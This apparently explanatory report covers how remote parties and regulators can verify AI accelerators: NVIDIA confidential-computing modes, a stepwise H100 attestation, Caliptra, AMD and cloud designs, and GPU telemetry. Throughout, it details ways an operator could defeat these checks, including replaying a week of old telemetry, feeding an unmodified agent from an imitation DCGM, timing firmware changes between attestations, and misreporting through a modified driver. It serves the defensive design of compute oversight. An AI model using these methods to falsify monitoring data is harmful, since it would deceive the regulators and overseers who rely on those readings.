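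One virtual machine has all the links, so no other tenant can use them. The main remaining risk is that someone could attach a probe to the NVLink wiring or take over a switch. This risk matters more when the machine's owner is the one being monitored.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink too. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, its NVLink hardware has its own encryption circuits that run at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with encrypted NVLink and up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but the release notes for driver 580, from the same month, still listed a limit of one GPU per virtual machine outside Protected PCIe and described it as temporary. A user in the forum thread later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked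 with driver 590.

The mistaken claim may come from that old limit. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software now list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and NVIDIA says that B200 and B300 servers support up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. The notes list the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell product, for single-GPU use only.

| System | GPUs protected together | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
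|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |

Customers may also be able to choose how to divide a server. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, says Blackwell servers can protect groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. But according to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page, confidential containers require all the GPUs on a host to go to one virtual machine, so the options probably depend on the software.

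Blackwell's hardware can also encrypt the PCIe link to the CPU directly and give the GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory, if the CPU supports this too. At present, the driver instead encrypts data in software and puts it in a shared area of memory, called a bounce buffer, where the GPU reads it. When NVIDIA introduced this method on the H100, the CPU's encryption speed limited transfers to about 4 gigabytes a second. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

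Vera Rubin extends protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and says the chips are in full production. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. These claims come from the vendor and the trade press, whereas Gu and colleagues experimented on a single H100. They could not test even Protected PCIe because their machine did not support it.

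## How can a remote party check what a chip is and what it runs?

Before a company sends a decryption key for its model to a customer's server, it has to decide whether to believe the server's signed reports. The company cannot physically inspect the machine, and the reports arrive through software that the customer may control, but it can check the signatures against a certificate it already trusts. A regulator could use the same procedure to check which chips a data centre was using.

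### One attestation, step by step

Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100 by intercepting function calls in NVIDIA's attestation software and driver. Their verifier ran inside the confidential virtual machine, but a verifier elsewhere can make the same checks if someone sends it the evidence:

1. The verifier generates a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU through the driver with a request for a report.
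2. It fetches five certificates that link the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA.
3. It replaces the root certificate in this chain with its own trusted copy, then checks the signature on each certificate.
4. It asks NVIDIA whether each certificate is still good.
5. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the nonce.
6. It reads the driver and firmware versions in the report, fetches NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions, and compares them with the report's 64 measurement records.

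The five certificates come from different places:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The chip's device identity key |
| Device identity | GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key |
| Provisioner | Driver | NVIDIA's model key |
| Model | Driver | NVIDIA's root key |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's root key |

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats any other number of certificates as an error.

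### What each check catches

An operator who has no H100 might write a program that imitates one. He generates all the keys himself, puts NVIDIA's name on his own root certificate and issues the other four certificates beneath it. Every signature in this chain is valid, but the forgery fails at step 3 because the real root key did not sign his model certificate.

If the operator obtains an identity key leaked from a real H100, his forged reports will pass step 3, but they will fail step 4 if NVIDIA knows about the leak and has revoked the chip's certificate. To check for revocation, the verifier uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which NVIDIA's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists a separate nonce as an optional part of this request. A verifier should include it, because otherwise the operator might replay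 a "good" answer from before the leak.

Revocation is especially important because the chip's own certificates may never expire. Intel (2026) shows an example result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the certificate expiry date is 31 December 9999.

An operator with a real H100 could save a report while the chip is running approved firmware, then change the firmware and submit the old report. Step 5 would detect the old report by its wrong nonce or, if the operator had edited the nonce, by a signature that no longer matches.

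An attacker who steals a key from a flawed older firmware release cannot use it to vouch for a newer one. The attestation certificate contains a firmware identifier that must match the report, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a guide to the contents of an attestation result.

Step 6 catches firmware or settings that NVIDIA has not approved. The reference measurements come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS, the firmware in the card's flash memory. The verifier checks each manifest's certificates against a second trusted root, because otherwise the operator could write a manifest to match their own firmware. According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the hardware's configuration, its firmware, its state during start-up, some settings that can change while it runs, and the low-level code that the driver loads. A GPU in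 developer mode can fail this comparison even if all its firmware is genuine.

Old firmware can still pass attestation, because the verifier fetches the manifest for whichever version the GPU reports. A flawed old release will therefore match its own manifest. NVIDIA can withdraw a release by revoking the manifest's certificate, and the verifier can set its own minimum version.

The result of a remote check depends partly on policy. Until December 2024, NVIDIA's online verifier accepted pre-release drivers whose manifest certificates were on "hold", according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. Users now have to request that exception.

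All six steps can succeed with a report that the operator has borrowed from a genuine GPU in another machine.

### Local and remote verification

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. The first hosts the manifests, which anyone can list and download, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body. The second reports whether a certificate has been revoked. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), can do the whole verification.

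NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes two ways to compare a GPU's evidence with reference values. In remote verification, a program on the server collects the evidence and sends it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns the result in a signed file called a token. In local verification, NVIDIA's software compares them on the user's own machine.

In the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, NVIDIA calls the remote method the most secure. It has an advantage when the operator is untrustworthy, because he could alter a verifier on his own machine to always report success, but he cannot forge NVIDIA's signature on a token. But a regulator could get the same protection by running the local verifier on its own computer, with its own nonce and the GPU's original report. It would then see the outcome of each check without having to trust NRAS.

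It would still depend on NVIDIA for the reference measurements and revocation answers. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost that stores copies of both on site, for networks with no internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. The site also has to keep the copies up to date. If it refreshed its revocation data once a month, it could go on accepting a stolen key for weeks after NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

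NVIDIA's privacy notice says that the company collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs through its online services. NVIDIA could therefore see which chips someone was checking.

### Why the verifier also needs the CPU's report

A user of NVIDIA's developer forum loaded a modified driver on a Hopper system and found that the measurements still matched. The reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. A malicious driver could therefore leak the tenant's data or session keys while the GPU continued to produce valid reports.

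The CPU's report can help close this gap. TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, produces a signed report with hashes of Intel's TDX software, the virtual machine's first firmware and the software that loads after it. To cover the driver too, the virtual machine needs to check its files, for example with dm-verity, a Linux feature that detects changes to a disk.

Engineers at Intel and NVIDIA designed a scheme that combines the two reports. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, describe it as follows:

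1. A program in the virtual machine gets a nonce from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verification service.
2. The program collects a report from the CPU and, through the driver, another from the GPU. It sends both to Intel.
3. Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's report to NRAS.
4. NRAS checks the GPU's report and returns a signed token.
5. Intel checks NVIDIA's token and places it inside a token of its own.
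6. The company that holds the decryption key checks Intel's token and releases the key only if both chips have passed.

The current version handles up to eight GPUs per request, according to Intel. The token contains an overall pass or fail for the GPUs and a detailed result for each one. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can avoid this by running NVIDIA's verification software itself, but it still needs the manifests and revocation answers from NVIDIA.

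A token can contain valid reports from a CPU and a GPU that are not working together. The connection between them depends on the software in the virtual machine, which the CPU's report identifies and which then opens an encrypted session with the GPU. If the verifier does not recognise that software, it has little reason to believe that the GPU in the report is the one that will receive its data.

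Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for combined attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An optional field records whether all the components are provably bound to one another, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The proposal is a working draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, and it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. That assumption would exclude a model split across eight GPUs, although NVIDIA's hardware can protect such a model.

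The draft's example token also shows why a verifier should check more than the overall result. That result is "affirming", even though the Intel platform's status is "OutOfDate" and two security advisories apply to it. The values are only illustrative, but a company with stricter rules could reasonably refuse to send its key to such a machine.

A newer draft, IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), proposes instead that a root of trust for the whole platform sign one report containing hashes of the evidence from every device. An untrusted program could then collect and deliver the evidence, because any altered evidence would no longer match the signed hashes.

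### The test on Google Cloud

The security company CENSUS tried to combine the reports from an Intel CPU and an H100 on an early-access Google Cloud machine. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that Intel's combined service did not work there because of compatibility problems, so the team linked the two checks by hand.

The client first sent a nonce to the virtual machine, which created a new key pair and a certificate for it. The CPU's report included the nonce and a hash of that certificate. After checking the report, the client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the other end was using the same certificate, which showed that it was connected to the virtual machine it had just checked. Over this connection, the client requested the GPU's result from NVIDIA and later uploaded its workload.

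The virtual machine itself generated the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client had to trust the virtual machine's software to use a new one each time. This was reasonable only because the CPU's report had already identified that software.

The basic checks worked, but CENSUS could not independently verify everything the checks relied on. It could calculate some of the virtual machine's expected hashes in advance and check Google's firmware with a tool from Google, but Google had not published the firmware's source code. CENSUS also could not rebuild Intel's TDX module to confirm its hash. It found a bug while testing Intel's verification service, and concluded that customers should compare Intel's token with the CPU's original report instead of relying on the service's verdict alone.

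These tests date from April 2025. Intel now says it supports GPU attestation on some clouds, without naming them, so the compatibility problem may no longer exist. The forum reply's point about the driver would still hold with a better cloud service, because it comes from how NVIDIA's attestation works.

### What a GPU attestation result leaves out

NVIDIA's list of claims (the individual statements in a result) includes the GPU's model and unique identifier, its driver and VBIOS versions, whether the measurements match, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. A verifier can conclude that a particular chip's key signed the report, and that the chip had certain firmware and settings when it took the measurements.

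The list has no separate entry for confidential mode. The measurements of the chip's configuration may cover it, but CENSUS had its virtual machine check the mode directly. The format Kostal and colleagues propose adds a "purpose" field, which can show the kind of confidential mode in use.

Nothing in the list identifies the AI model. The GPU receives the model's weights and programs as ordinary data after it has started, and NVIDIA has no reference hashes for them. A verifier can sometimes use the CPU's report to confirm that a particular model was available to a virtual machine. This requires that the machine's disk image contain the model, that the boot measurements cover the whole image, and that the verifier know the expected hash. Even then, the verifier cannot tell whether anyone ran the model.

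The result does not show how long a job lasted, because it contains no record of arithmetic operations or hours of use, and it does not name the customer. The example token for Azure includes a virtual machine identifier, but a verifier would need the cloud company's records to connect that to a person or business.

The attestation result does not include the chip's location. NVIDIA can see the IP address a request came from, but the request may have passed through a server in another country. Estimating the location requires separate measurements, such as how quickly the chip replies.

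### From the check to later use

An attestation result describes the chip as it was when it produced the evidence. Kostal and colleagues say that a combined result does not update if the machine changes, and that any change requires a full new attestation. The token in their example is valid for eight hours. If a verifier accepts a newly issued token at 9 a.m. and the operator resets the GPU with different settings at 10 a.m., the token will not expire until 5 p.m.

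A tenant has some protection during those hours because a reset destroys the session keys. The tenant's virtual machine would lose contact with the GPU and could require a new report before reconnecting. A regulator who only receives tokens has no such connection, so they would not detect a reset this way.

An attacker might also exploit a bug to take control of approved firmware after the chip has measured it. The hash of the original file would stay the same. NVIDIA's measurements include some settings that can change at runtime. These measurements might reveal certain attacks, but not necessarily this one.

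Yeluri and colleagues suggest repeating attestation periodically, at intervals set by the verifier's policy. With a new nonce each time, the verifier learns the chip's state at each check. If it checks every hour on the hour, an operator can change the firmware at five past and restore it at five to. Random checks make this riskier for him. With an average of r checks an hour, the chance that a change lasting d hours falls entirely between checks is

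P(missed) = e^(−rd)

If checks come at random times and average one an hour, a change that lasts half an hour goes undetected 61 per cent of the time, and one that lasts two hours about 14 per cent.

This calculation assumes the operator must answer immediately. An operator who can blame a network fault and reply 20 minutes later may have time to restore the approved firmware first. The verifier therefore needs a deadline shorter than the time needed to reset the GPU and reload its firmware, and a rule for handling late replies. A signed count of restarts would also help. The TPM 2.0 standard for PC security chips provides one, but NVIDIA's list of claims does not include one.

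Even a restart counter would not detect a change of workload. The owner of a data centre could stop running finished models and start training a new one without resetting any GPUs. The firmware and settings could stay the same, and every report would still match NVIDIA's reference measurements.

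## How do designs other than NVIDIA's work?

NVIDIA publishes little about its security processors, so anyone who checks a GPU's signed report has to trust much of the underlying design without being able to inspect it. In 2022, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft announced Caliptra, a root of trust whose circuit design and firmware anyone can read. AMD also builds security features into its accelerators, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei design accelerators too.

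### Caliptra's core

Caliptra is a ready-made block that a chip company copies into its own design. CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the code, lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's accelerators) among the block's targets in its introduction, *Caliptra*. The version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) puts the block's area at about a quarter of a square millimetre.

The Caliptra block contains a small 32-bit processor called VeeR EL2, read-only memory (ROM), cryptographic circuits and a key vault. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, show that Caliptra's firmware cannot read the keys in the vault and can use them only through the cryptographic circuits. The hardware also locks the memory that holds the running program once the code in ROM has finished running, so a firmware bug should not let an attacker rewrite that program.

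In the simpler of its two modes, called passive mode, Caliptra works alongside the chip's own start-up code:

1. At power-on, the chip's ROM and Caliptra's ROM start together.
2. When Caliptra is ready, the chip's ROM gives it Caliptra's firmware.
3. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures on that firmware, records its hash and starts it.
4. The chip loads the rest of its firmware in stages. Each stage checks and hashes the next, and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it.
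5. Caliptra signs reports containing the hashes it has received.

Some of the chip's firmware may have to run before Caliptra's own firmware is ready. Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight hashes during that time. If the chip needs to send more, attestation has to stay off until the next full restart, because the record would be missing some of the code that ran.

In passive mode, Caliptra verifies only its own firmware. For everything else, it relies on the hashes that the rest of the chip supplies, even if they are wrong.

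### The subsystem in version 2

Version 2 of Caliptra offers chip makers a fuller subsystem, in which Caliptra also approves the chip's other firmware. The subsystem adds a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), for firmware specific to each chip, as well as controllers for the fuses and for the chip's move from factory to normal use.

The subsystem starts through "streaming boot", in which a component outside the chip, typically the server's management controller, sends in the firmware. Caliptra's ROM first verifies Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra then verifies a manifest for the rest of the chip and approves the MCU's firmware. The MCU fetches everything else, and Caliptra must approve each piece. A chip whose stored firmware is corrupt can recover by receiving a fresh copy this way.

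The complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). About 62 per cent of them are in the cryptographic circuits, the key vault and the logic that moves keys.

### Two signatures on the firmware

In Caliptra's specification, the ROM hashes the public keys that come with the firmware and refuses to continue if the result differs from the hash of the vendor's approved keys held in the chip's fuses. The public description of NVIDIA's boot does not include this step. Caliptra's ROM then checks that the vendor has not revoked the key, that the signature is valid and that each part of the firmware has the right hash.

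The firmware also needs a signature from the chip's owner, such as a cloud company, whereas an H100 requires only NVIDIA's signature. The owner's key hash can also go in the fuses, and Caliptra then rejects firmware that the owner has not signed. A cloud company could use this to block a vendor's update until its own engineers had reviewed it. If those fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts any owner key but includes its hash in the attestation certificate.

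For rollback protection, Caliptra keeps the minimum firmware version in fuses, which can count up to at least 64. A vendor can disable this check permanently by burning another fuse. That setting is part of the measurements, so a verifier can tell whether the protection is on.

### An identity that the owner can renew

In a chip with Caliptra, fuses hold an encrypted random seed. At power-on, the hardware decrypts the seed, derives the device identity key from it and erases the decrypted copy. Caliptra then uses the DICE method to derive attestation keys that depend on its firmware. Its certificates record whether someone has opened the chip's debugging port. The hardware wipes its secrets before the port opens.

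The key that decrypts the seed is part of the circuit design, so every chip of that type has the same key. CHIPS Alliance treats such shared keys as having little lasting value, because an attacker could destroy one chip to extract the key for all of them. The fuses therefore need physical shielding too.

An H100 customer cannot tell whether the factory kept a copy of the chip's identity key. Caliptra reduces this problem in two ways. In the Caliptra subsystem, the chip can generate its own seed during manufacture, so the factory does not have to supply one. After delivery, the owner can also have the chip burn another secret into 32 bytes of spare fuses. Caliptra combines this secret with the seed to make a second identity key. Someone who stole the seed at the factory could still impersonate the original identity but could not calculate the second key.

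The owner has to register the new key when installing the chip. Someone who has stolen the factory seed could try to register a forged key then, so the owner needs another way to confirm that the key comes from the real chip. If the owner is the one being monitored, an inspector would have to supervise the registration.

### A record of every firmware update

Caliptra can update its firmware without restarting the chip. A report that lists only the current version would not show whether the chip had run a flawed version earlier. Caliptra therefore keeps some measurements in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. It has 32 measurement registers of 384 bits each. To add a measurement m, the hardware calculates

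new value = H(old value, m)

Suppose a chip starts with version A, updates to the flawed version B and then to the repaired version C. If a, b and c are the hashes of the three versions, the register goes through these values:

- R₁ = H(0, a)
- R₂ = H(R₁, b)
- R₃ = H(R₂, c)

The operator gives the verifier a log of the updates, along with a signed report containing R₃. If the operator removes B from the log, the verifier calculates H(H(0, a), c), which does not match R₃. The log therefore needs no separate protection. Version B cannot erase its hash either, because Caliptra adds it before B starts. But B could have altered other measurements, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, so a verifier who finds B in the log should distrust those too.

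Caliptra also counts how many times each of the chip's other components restarts or updates, a count that NVIDIA's list of attestation claims does not include. If a component starts with firmware A, restarts once, updates to B and restarts twice more, its counter reads 4 and its register reflects the sequence A, A, B, B, B.

All these records reset when the chip loses power. An operator could run version B for a week, cut the power, start the chip with version C and present records that don't include version B. A regulator would have to check often enough to notice the power cut, or have a separate counter that keeps its value without power.

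### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve methods that today's chips use. CHIPS Alliance (2025) highlights two replacements in its announcement of version 2.1. ML-DSA is for signatures, and ML-KEM is for agreeing on encryption keys. ML-KEM matters even before such a computer exists, because an eavesdropper could record traffic now and decrypt it later.

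The announcement also lists streaming boot and ownership transfer, which lets an owner endorse the code that runs on the chip. Some of these features are older than the announcement suggests. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* dates ML-DSA firmware signatures and the subsystem to version 2.0, and ML-KEM to 2.1. Version 2.1 also adds key management for self-encrypting storage drives, which has little to do with accelerators.

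Version 2.2 will let chips use USB 2.0 for streaming boot. Google, Microsoft and the non-profit lowRISC have expanded the tests for the design. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists talks on both subjects at a conference in October 2026. Its release list ends at 2.1, so version 2.2 may not be finished.

### Which accelerators contain Caliptra?

Google, Microsoft and AMD have announced plans to use Caliptra, but in those announcements they did not identify an AI accelerator that ships with it. The 2.0 specification describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, a chip-industry term meaning that the companies plan to include it in a future generation. Those chips could include Google's TPU and Microsoft's Maia accelerator, but neither is named in the commitment.

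Bryankel reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0, again without naming a chip. According to Converge Digest (2025), AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, described AMD's support for Caliptra in a speech. He also said the MI400 accelerator would support attestation under the standards of the Open Compute Project, the industry group where Caliptra began. A chip can meet those standards without containing Caliptra.

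Axiado makes the clearest product claim. It says its server control chip, which is not an AI accelerator, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option.

### AMD's Instinct accelerators

AMD's server CPUs contain the AMD Secure Processor, which AMD describes as a separate processor that manages keys, runs secure boot and verifies firmware. AMD's Instinct GPUs may have something similar, but that description is about CPUs.

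AMD lists secure boot, secure updates and recovery, and DICE identity and attestation among the security features of its MI350 series. It also lists protection for the Infinity Fabric links between GPUs, and says elsewhere that the series encrypts GPU communication. For confidential computing, AMD recommends pairing one model, the MI350P, with its EPYC 9005 CPUs, which can run confidential virtual machines.

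These are marketing descriptions. To check an MI350 remotely, a verifier would also need to know the format of its reports and have AMD's certificates and reference measurements. The descriptions are not evidence about the older MI300 series, which may lack some of these features.

AMD gives more detail about the newer MI400 series, which it said at launch had secure boot and encrypted GPU-to-GPU links (AMD, 2026). In a white paper on the MI455X, the model for large AI systems, AMD says the chip has its own root of trust and supports SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's driver and GPU use to open a secure session. It also supports a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O, AMD's name for extending that protection to data moving between devices.

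AMD's Helios rack links up to 72 MI455X GPUs, the same number of GPUs as in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. A circuit at each GPU's network interface can encrypt traffic with AES-256-GCM. The white paper calls this encryption optional, but an AMD leaflet (2026) advertises "universal link encryption". Both could be true if the hardware can encrypt every link but the operator can turn encryption off. A tenant would then need an attestation report that shows whether encryption is on.

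The leaflet also lists "runtime attestation" and memory encryption, whereas the H100 keeps data unencrypted in the memory inside its package. In *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, AMD promises "continuous attestation at every layer". Such attestation could help a verifier detect changes between start-up and the next restart, but neither document explains what the chip measures or how often. Helios is a reference design for other manufacturers to build, and AMD expected large deployments in the second half of 2026. For now, the evidence for these features comes mainly from AMD itself.

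### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei

Cloud companies have long used security chips that sit outside the main processor. Google developed Titan for its servers and later helped start OpenTitan, an open design for security chips. Microsoft uses Cerberus to protect the firmware of its servers' management controllers. Microsoft's Russinovich and a colleague introduced Hydra, a management controller with a built-in root of trust, in the post announcing Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* describes Google's and Microsoft's separate chips as roots of trust for the server and notes that no standard equivalent existed inside individual processors.

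A separate security chip is easier to bypass than security hardware built into the accelerator. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can insert a device between the security chip and the firmware storage. The security chip could then check one version of the firmware while the processor ran another. The equivalent connection inside an accelerator would be harder to reach.

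Amazon's Trainium accelerators run in servers based on Nitro, Amazon's own system of cards and security chips for running virtual machines. Even if Nitro has checked the server, a tenant would still need evidence about the firmware inside the Trainium chip. A verifier would need the same kind of evidence from Huawei's Ascend chips. Google, Microsoft and AMD have announced plans to use Caliptra, but those plans do not apply to Trainium or Ascend.

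A cloud company that designs its own accelerator can be both vendor and operator. The vendor's signature on the firmware then gives a regulator much less protection, because the company being monitored may control the signing key. It could sign firmware that misreports the chip's activity, and that firmware would pass the chip's signature check.

### The designs compared

| Design | Location of the root | Who signs the firmware | Can outsiders attest the chip? | Is the design open? |
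|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Inside the GPU, with an external security chip on some boards | NVIDIA | Yes, using NVIDIA's certificates and reference measurements | No |
| Caliptra core | Inside the host chip | Vendor and owner sign Caliptra's firmware; the chip maker sets the rules for the rest | Yes, if the vendor supplies certificates and reference measurements | Yes, but the rest of the chip may be closed |
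| Caliptra subsystem | Inside the host chip | Vendor and owner sign Caliptra's firmware; Caliptra also authorises the rest | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but the rest of the chip may be closed |
| AMD MI350 series | Unclear | Presumably AMD | AMD says the series supports attestation | No |
| AMD MI455X | Inside the GPU | Presumably AMD | AMD says the chip supports attestation | Unclear whether it uses Caliptra |

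### What open hardware code can prove

Engineers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves and changes between the circuit's storage elements. Caliptra's founders publish this code, along with the source code of its ROM and firmware. Auditors can read the RTL code to check, for example, that no path lets the firmware read a private key. They can also simulate the circuit, rerun the published tests and see which parts of the design those tests cover.

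Microsoft hired NCC Group, a security company, to assess the ROM and firmware of Caliptra version 0.9. The Caliptra team had fixed all the reported problems by October 2023, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). Bryankel says that independent companies also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has certain properties.

Openness is especially useful for firmware. If the build process is reproducible, an auditor can compile the published source code, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in a chip's signed report. A match is good evidence that the chip loaded that firmware, provided the hardware measures and reports it correctly.

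The auditor cannot check the hardware in the same way. The circuit produces the report, so an altered circuit with a genuine key could sign the hashes of unaltered firmware. A hidden change might, for instance, make the circuit leak the private key in response to a secret command but otherwise behave normally.

Someone could make such a change at several points between the published code and the finished chip. The chip company connects Caliptra to its own fuses, memory and source of random numbers. Software turns the RTL into logic gates, engineers arrange the gates on the chip, and a factory manufactures it. CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use the code without modification, but its specification excludes the physical design, the factory's components and testing after manufacture. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the four founding companies control the project's trademark for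 compliant products. The trademark can discourage a company from changing the design, but it cannot show what is inside a particular chip.

An auditor could remove a chip's layers one by one and compare microscope images with the intended layout. This usually destroys the chip, so it provides evidence only about a sample. If the vendor altered every chip, one careful examination might be enough to find the change. If someone altered only a fraction f of a large batch, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all clean is

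P(missed) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips were altered, an auditor who examined 100 would miss the problem 37 per cent of the time. Examining 300 would reduce this to 5 per cent. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every altered chip examined, which would be difficult in a block with more than a million gates.

The auditor would also need the chip company's layout to compare against, because the public RTL does not determine where each gate goes. Even if Caliptra matched that layout exactly, the rest of the accelerator could still be closed. In passive mode, that includes the ROM that starts measuring the accelerator's other firmware.

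## What telemetry do accelerators report today, and can the operator falsify it?

Telemetry might show when a data centre switches from running finished models to training a new one, because power use, memory traffic and other measurements change with the work. Attestation cannot show this. NVIDIA's GPUs already produce a lot of telemetry, but the chip does not sign it, and outsiders normally receive it through software that the operator controls. An operator with administrator access can therefore falsify almost all of it without tampering with the hardware.

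### What a GPU reports

NVIDIA's monitoring software collects these measurements, among others:

| Measurement | Examples | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | How much of the time the GPU is busy | Finding idle GPUs |
| Power and clock speed | Watts drawn, and whether the chip has slowed itself down | Staying within the building's power limit |
| Temperature | Hot spots on the chip and its memory | Finding cooling problems |
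| Memory | Space in use and bandwidth | Finding bottlenecks |
| Links | Traffic and faults on NVLink, PCIe and the network | Finding bad cables and slow connections |
| Errors | Memory errors, and numbered fault codes called Xid errors | Replacing parts before they fail |

The basic utilisation figure is the share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, so a small program that leaves most of the chip idle can still push it to 100 per cent. The performance counters give finer measurements, but confidential mode switches them off.

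### One power reading, from sensor to dashboard

Suppose an H100 is drawing 650 watts at 2 p.m. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a guide to the software behind its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, shows the route such a reading takes after it leaves the GPU:

1. Sensors measure voltage and current, and firmware inside the GPU converts them into watts.
2. The driver, which runs on the host's CPU, asks the firmware for the figure.
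3. NVML, NVIDIA's library for managing GPUs, passes the figure from the driver to other programs.
4. A background program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects the readings for all the GPUs in the server.
5. The Fleet Intelligence agent, a small program on the same server, reads the figure from DCGM and saves it in a local database.
6. The agent sends its recent readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, once a minute by default.
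7. The service adds the figure to a graph on the operator's dashboard.

NVIDIA's signature protects the firmware in step 1. The software in steps 2 to 6 runs on the operator's server, where an administrator can replace it.

| Stage | Change a reading | Drop it | Replay an old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and GPU firmware | Needs a physical attack or a firmware flaw | Switch off the GPU | Needs a physical attack or a firmware flaw |
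| Driver | Load a modified driver | Unload the driver | Have a modified driver return saved readings |
| NVML and DCGM | Replace either one with an imitation | Stop DCGM | Have the imitation return saved readings |
| Agent and database | Run a modified agent or edit the database | Exclude the measurement or stop the agent | Copy old readings and give them new times |
| Connection to NVIDIA | Send invented readings with the agent's credentials | Block the connection | Send old readings with new times |
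| Dashboard | No obvious way, because NVIDIA hosts it | Mute the alerts | No obvious way |

Some of this requires no programming. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists settings that leave all metrics out of the exports, turn off individual measurements, or reduce exports to one a day. Another setting gives the address where the agent looks for DCGM. This is legitimate, since DCGM may run separately from the agent, but an administrator willing to write some code could point an unmodified agent at an imitation DCGM that always reports 200 watts.

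An operator who drops readings leaves a gap that a regulator could ask about, but he can avoid a gap by replaying old readings. He could record a week of telemetry while his GPUs answer chatbot queries, then play it back with new dates while they train a model. The readings would look realistic, including the lower use at night, because they are real measurements from an earlier week. A fresh random number protects an attestation report against replay, but NVIDIA's documentation describes no equivalent for the power and utilisation readings.

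The agent has to log in to export data. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, an administrator enrols each server with a token from NVIDIA, which the agent exchanges for a second token that it stores on the server and uses for later exports. The login and the encrypted connection can keep strangers from submitting data in the customer's name, but the administrator can copy the stored token. A valid token therefore shows that the sender has the customer's credentials, but it doesn't show that a particular GPU produced the reading.

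Attestation would not necessarily expose the fraud either, because the GPU's measurements do not cover the driver. A GPU could pass attestation while the driver misreported the GPU's power use.

### The route through the management controller

Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets staff monitor and restart the machine even when its operating system has crashed. It can typically read a GPU's temperature, power and health over its own connection to the board and send the readings over a separate management network. These readings do not pass through the host's operating system, driver, NVML or DCGM, so a modified driver does not affect them.

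Telemetry from the management controller is useful when different parties control the controller and the host. A customer who rents a whole server may have administrator access to the host while the cloud company keeps control of the management controller. If the customer makes the driver report 200 watts when the accelerator is drawing 650, the cloud company can still see the 650-watt reading through the controller.

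The controller's readings are much less useful to a regulator when the operator also runs the management network, because the operator can change or block them after they leave the controller. Secure boot can make the controller's firmware harder to replace, but it doesn't prevent this. The readings are also usually less detailed, and might show that a GPU is working hard but not which of its circuits are busy.

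Having two routes does make lying harder. A server's power supplies measure their own output, and the controller can usually read it. If eight GPUs each report 200 watts, or 1.6 kilowatts in total, while the power supplies deliver 8 kilowatts, some of the readings are probably false, because the CPUs and fans are unlikely to use the other 6.4 kilowatts. The operator would have to falsify both sets of readings consistently. A regulator's own meter on the building's electricity supply would be a better check than either route.

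### Fleet Intelligence becomes a requirement

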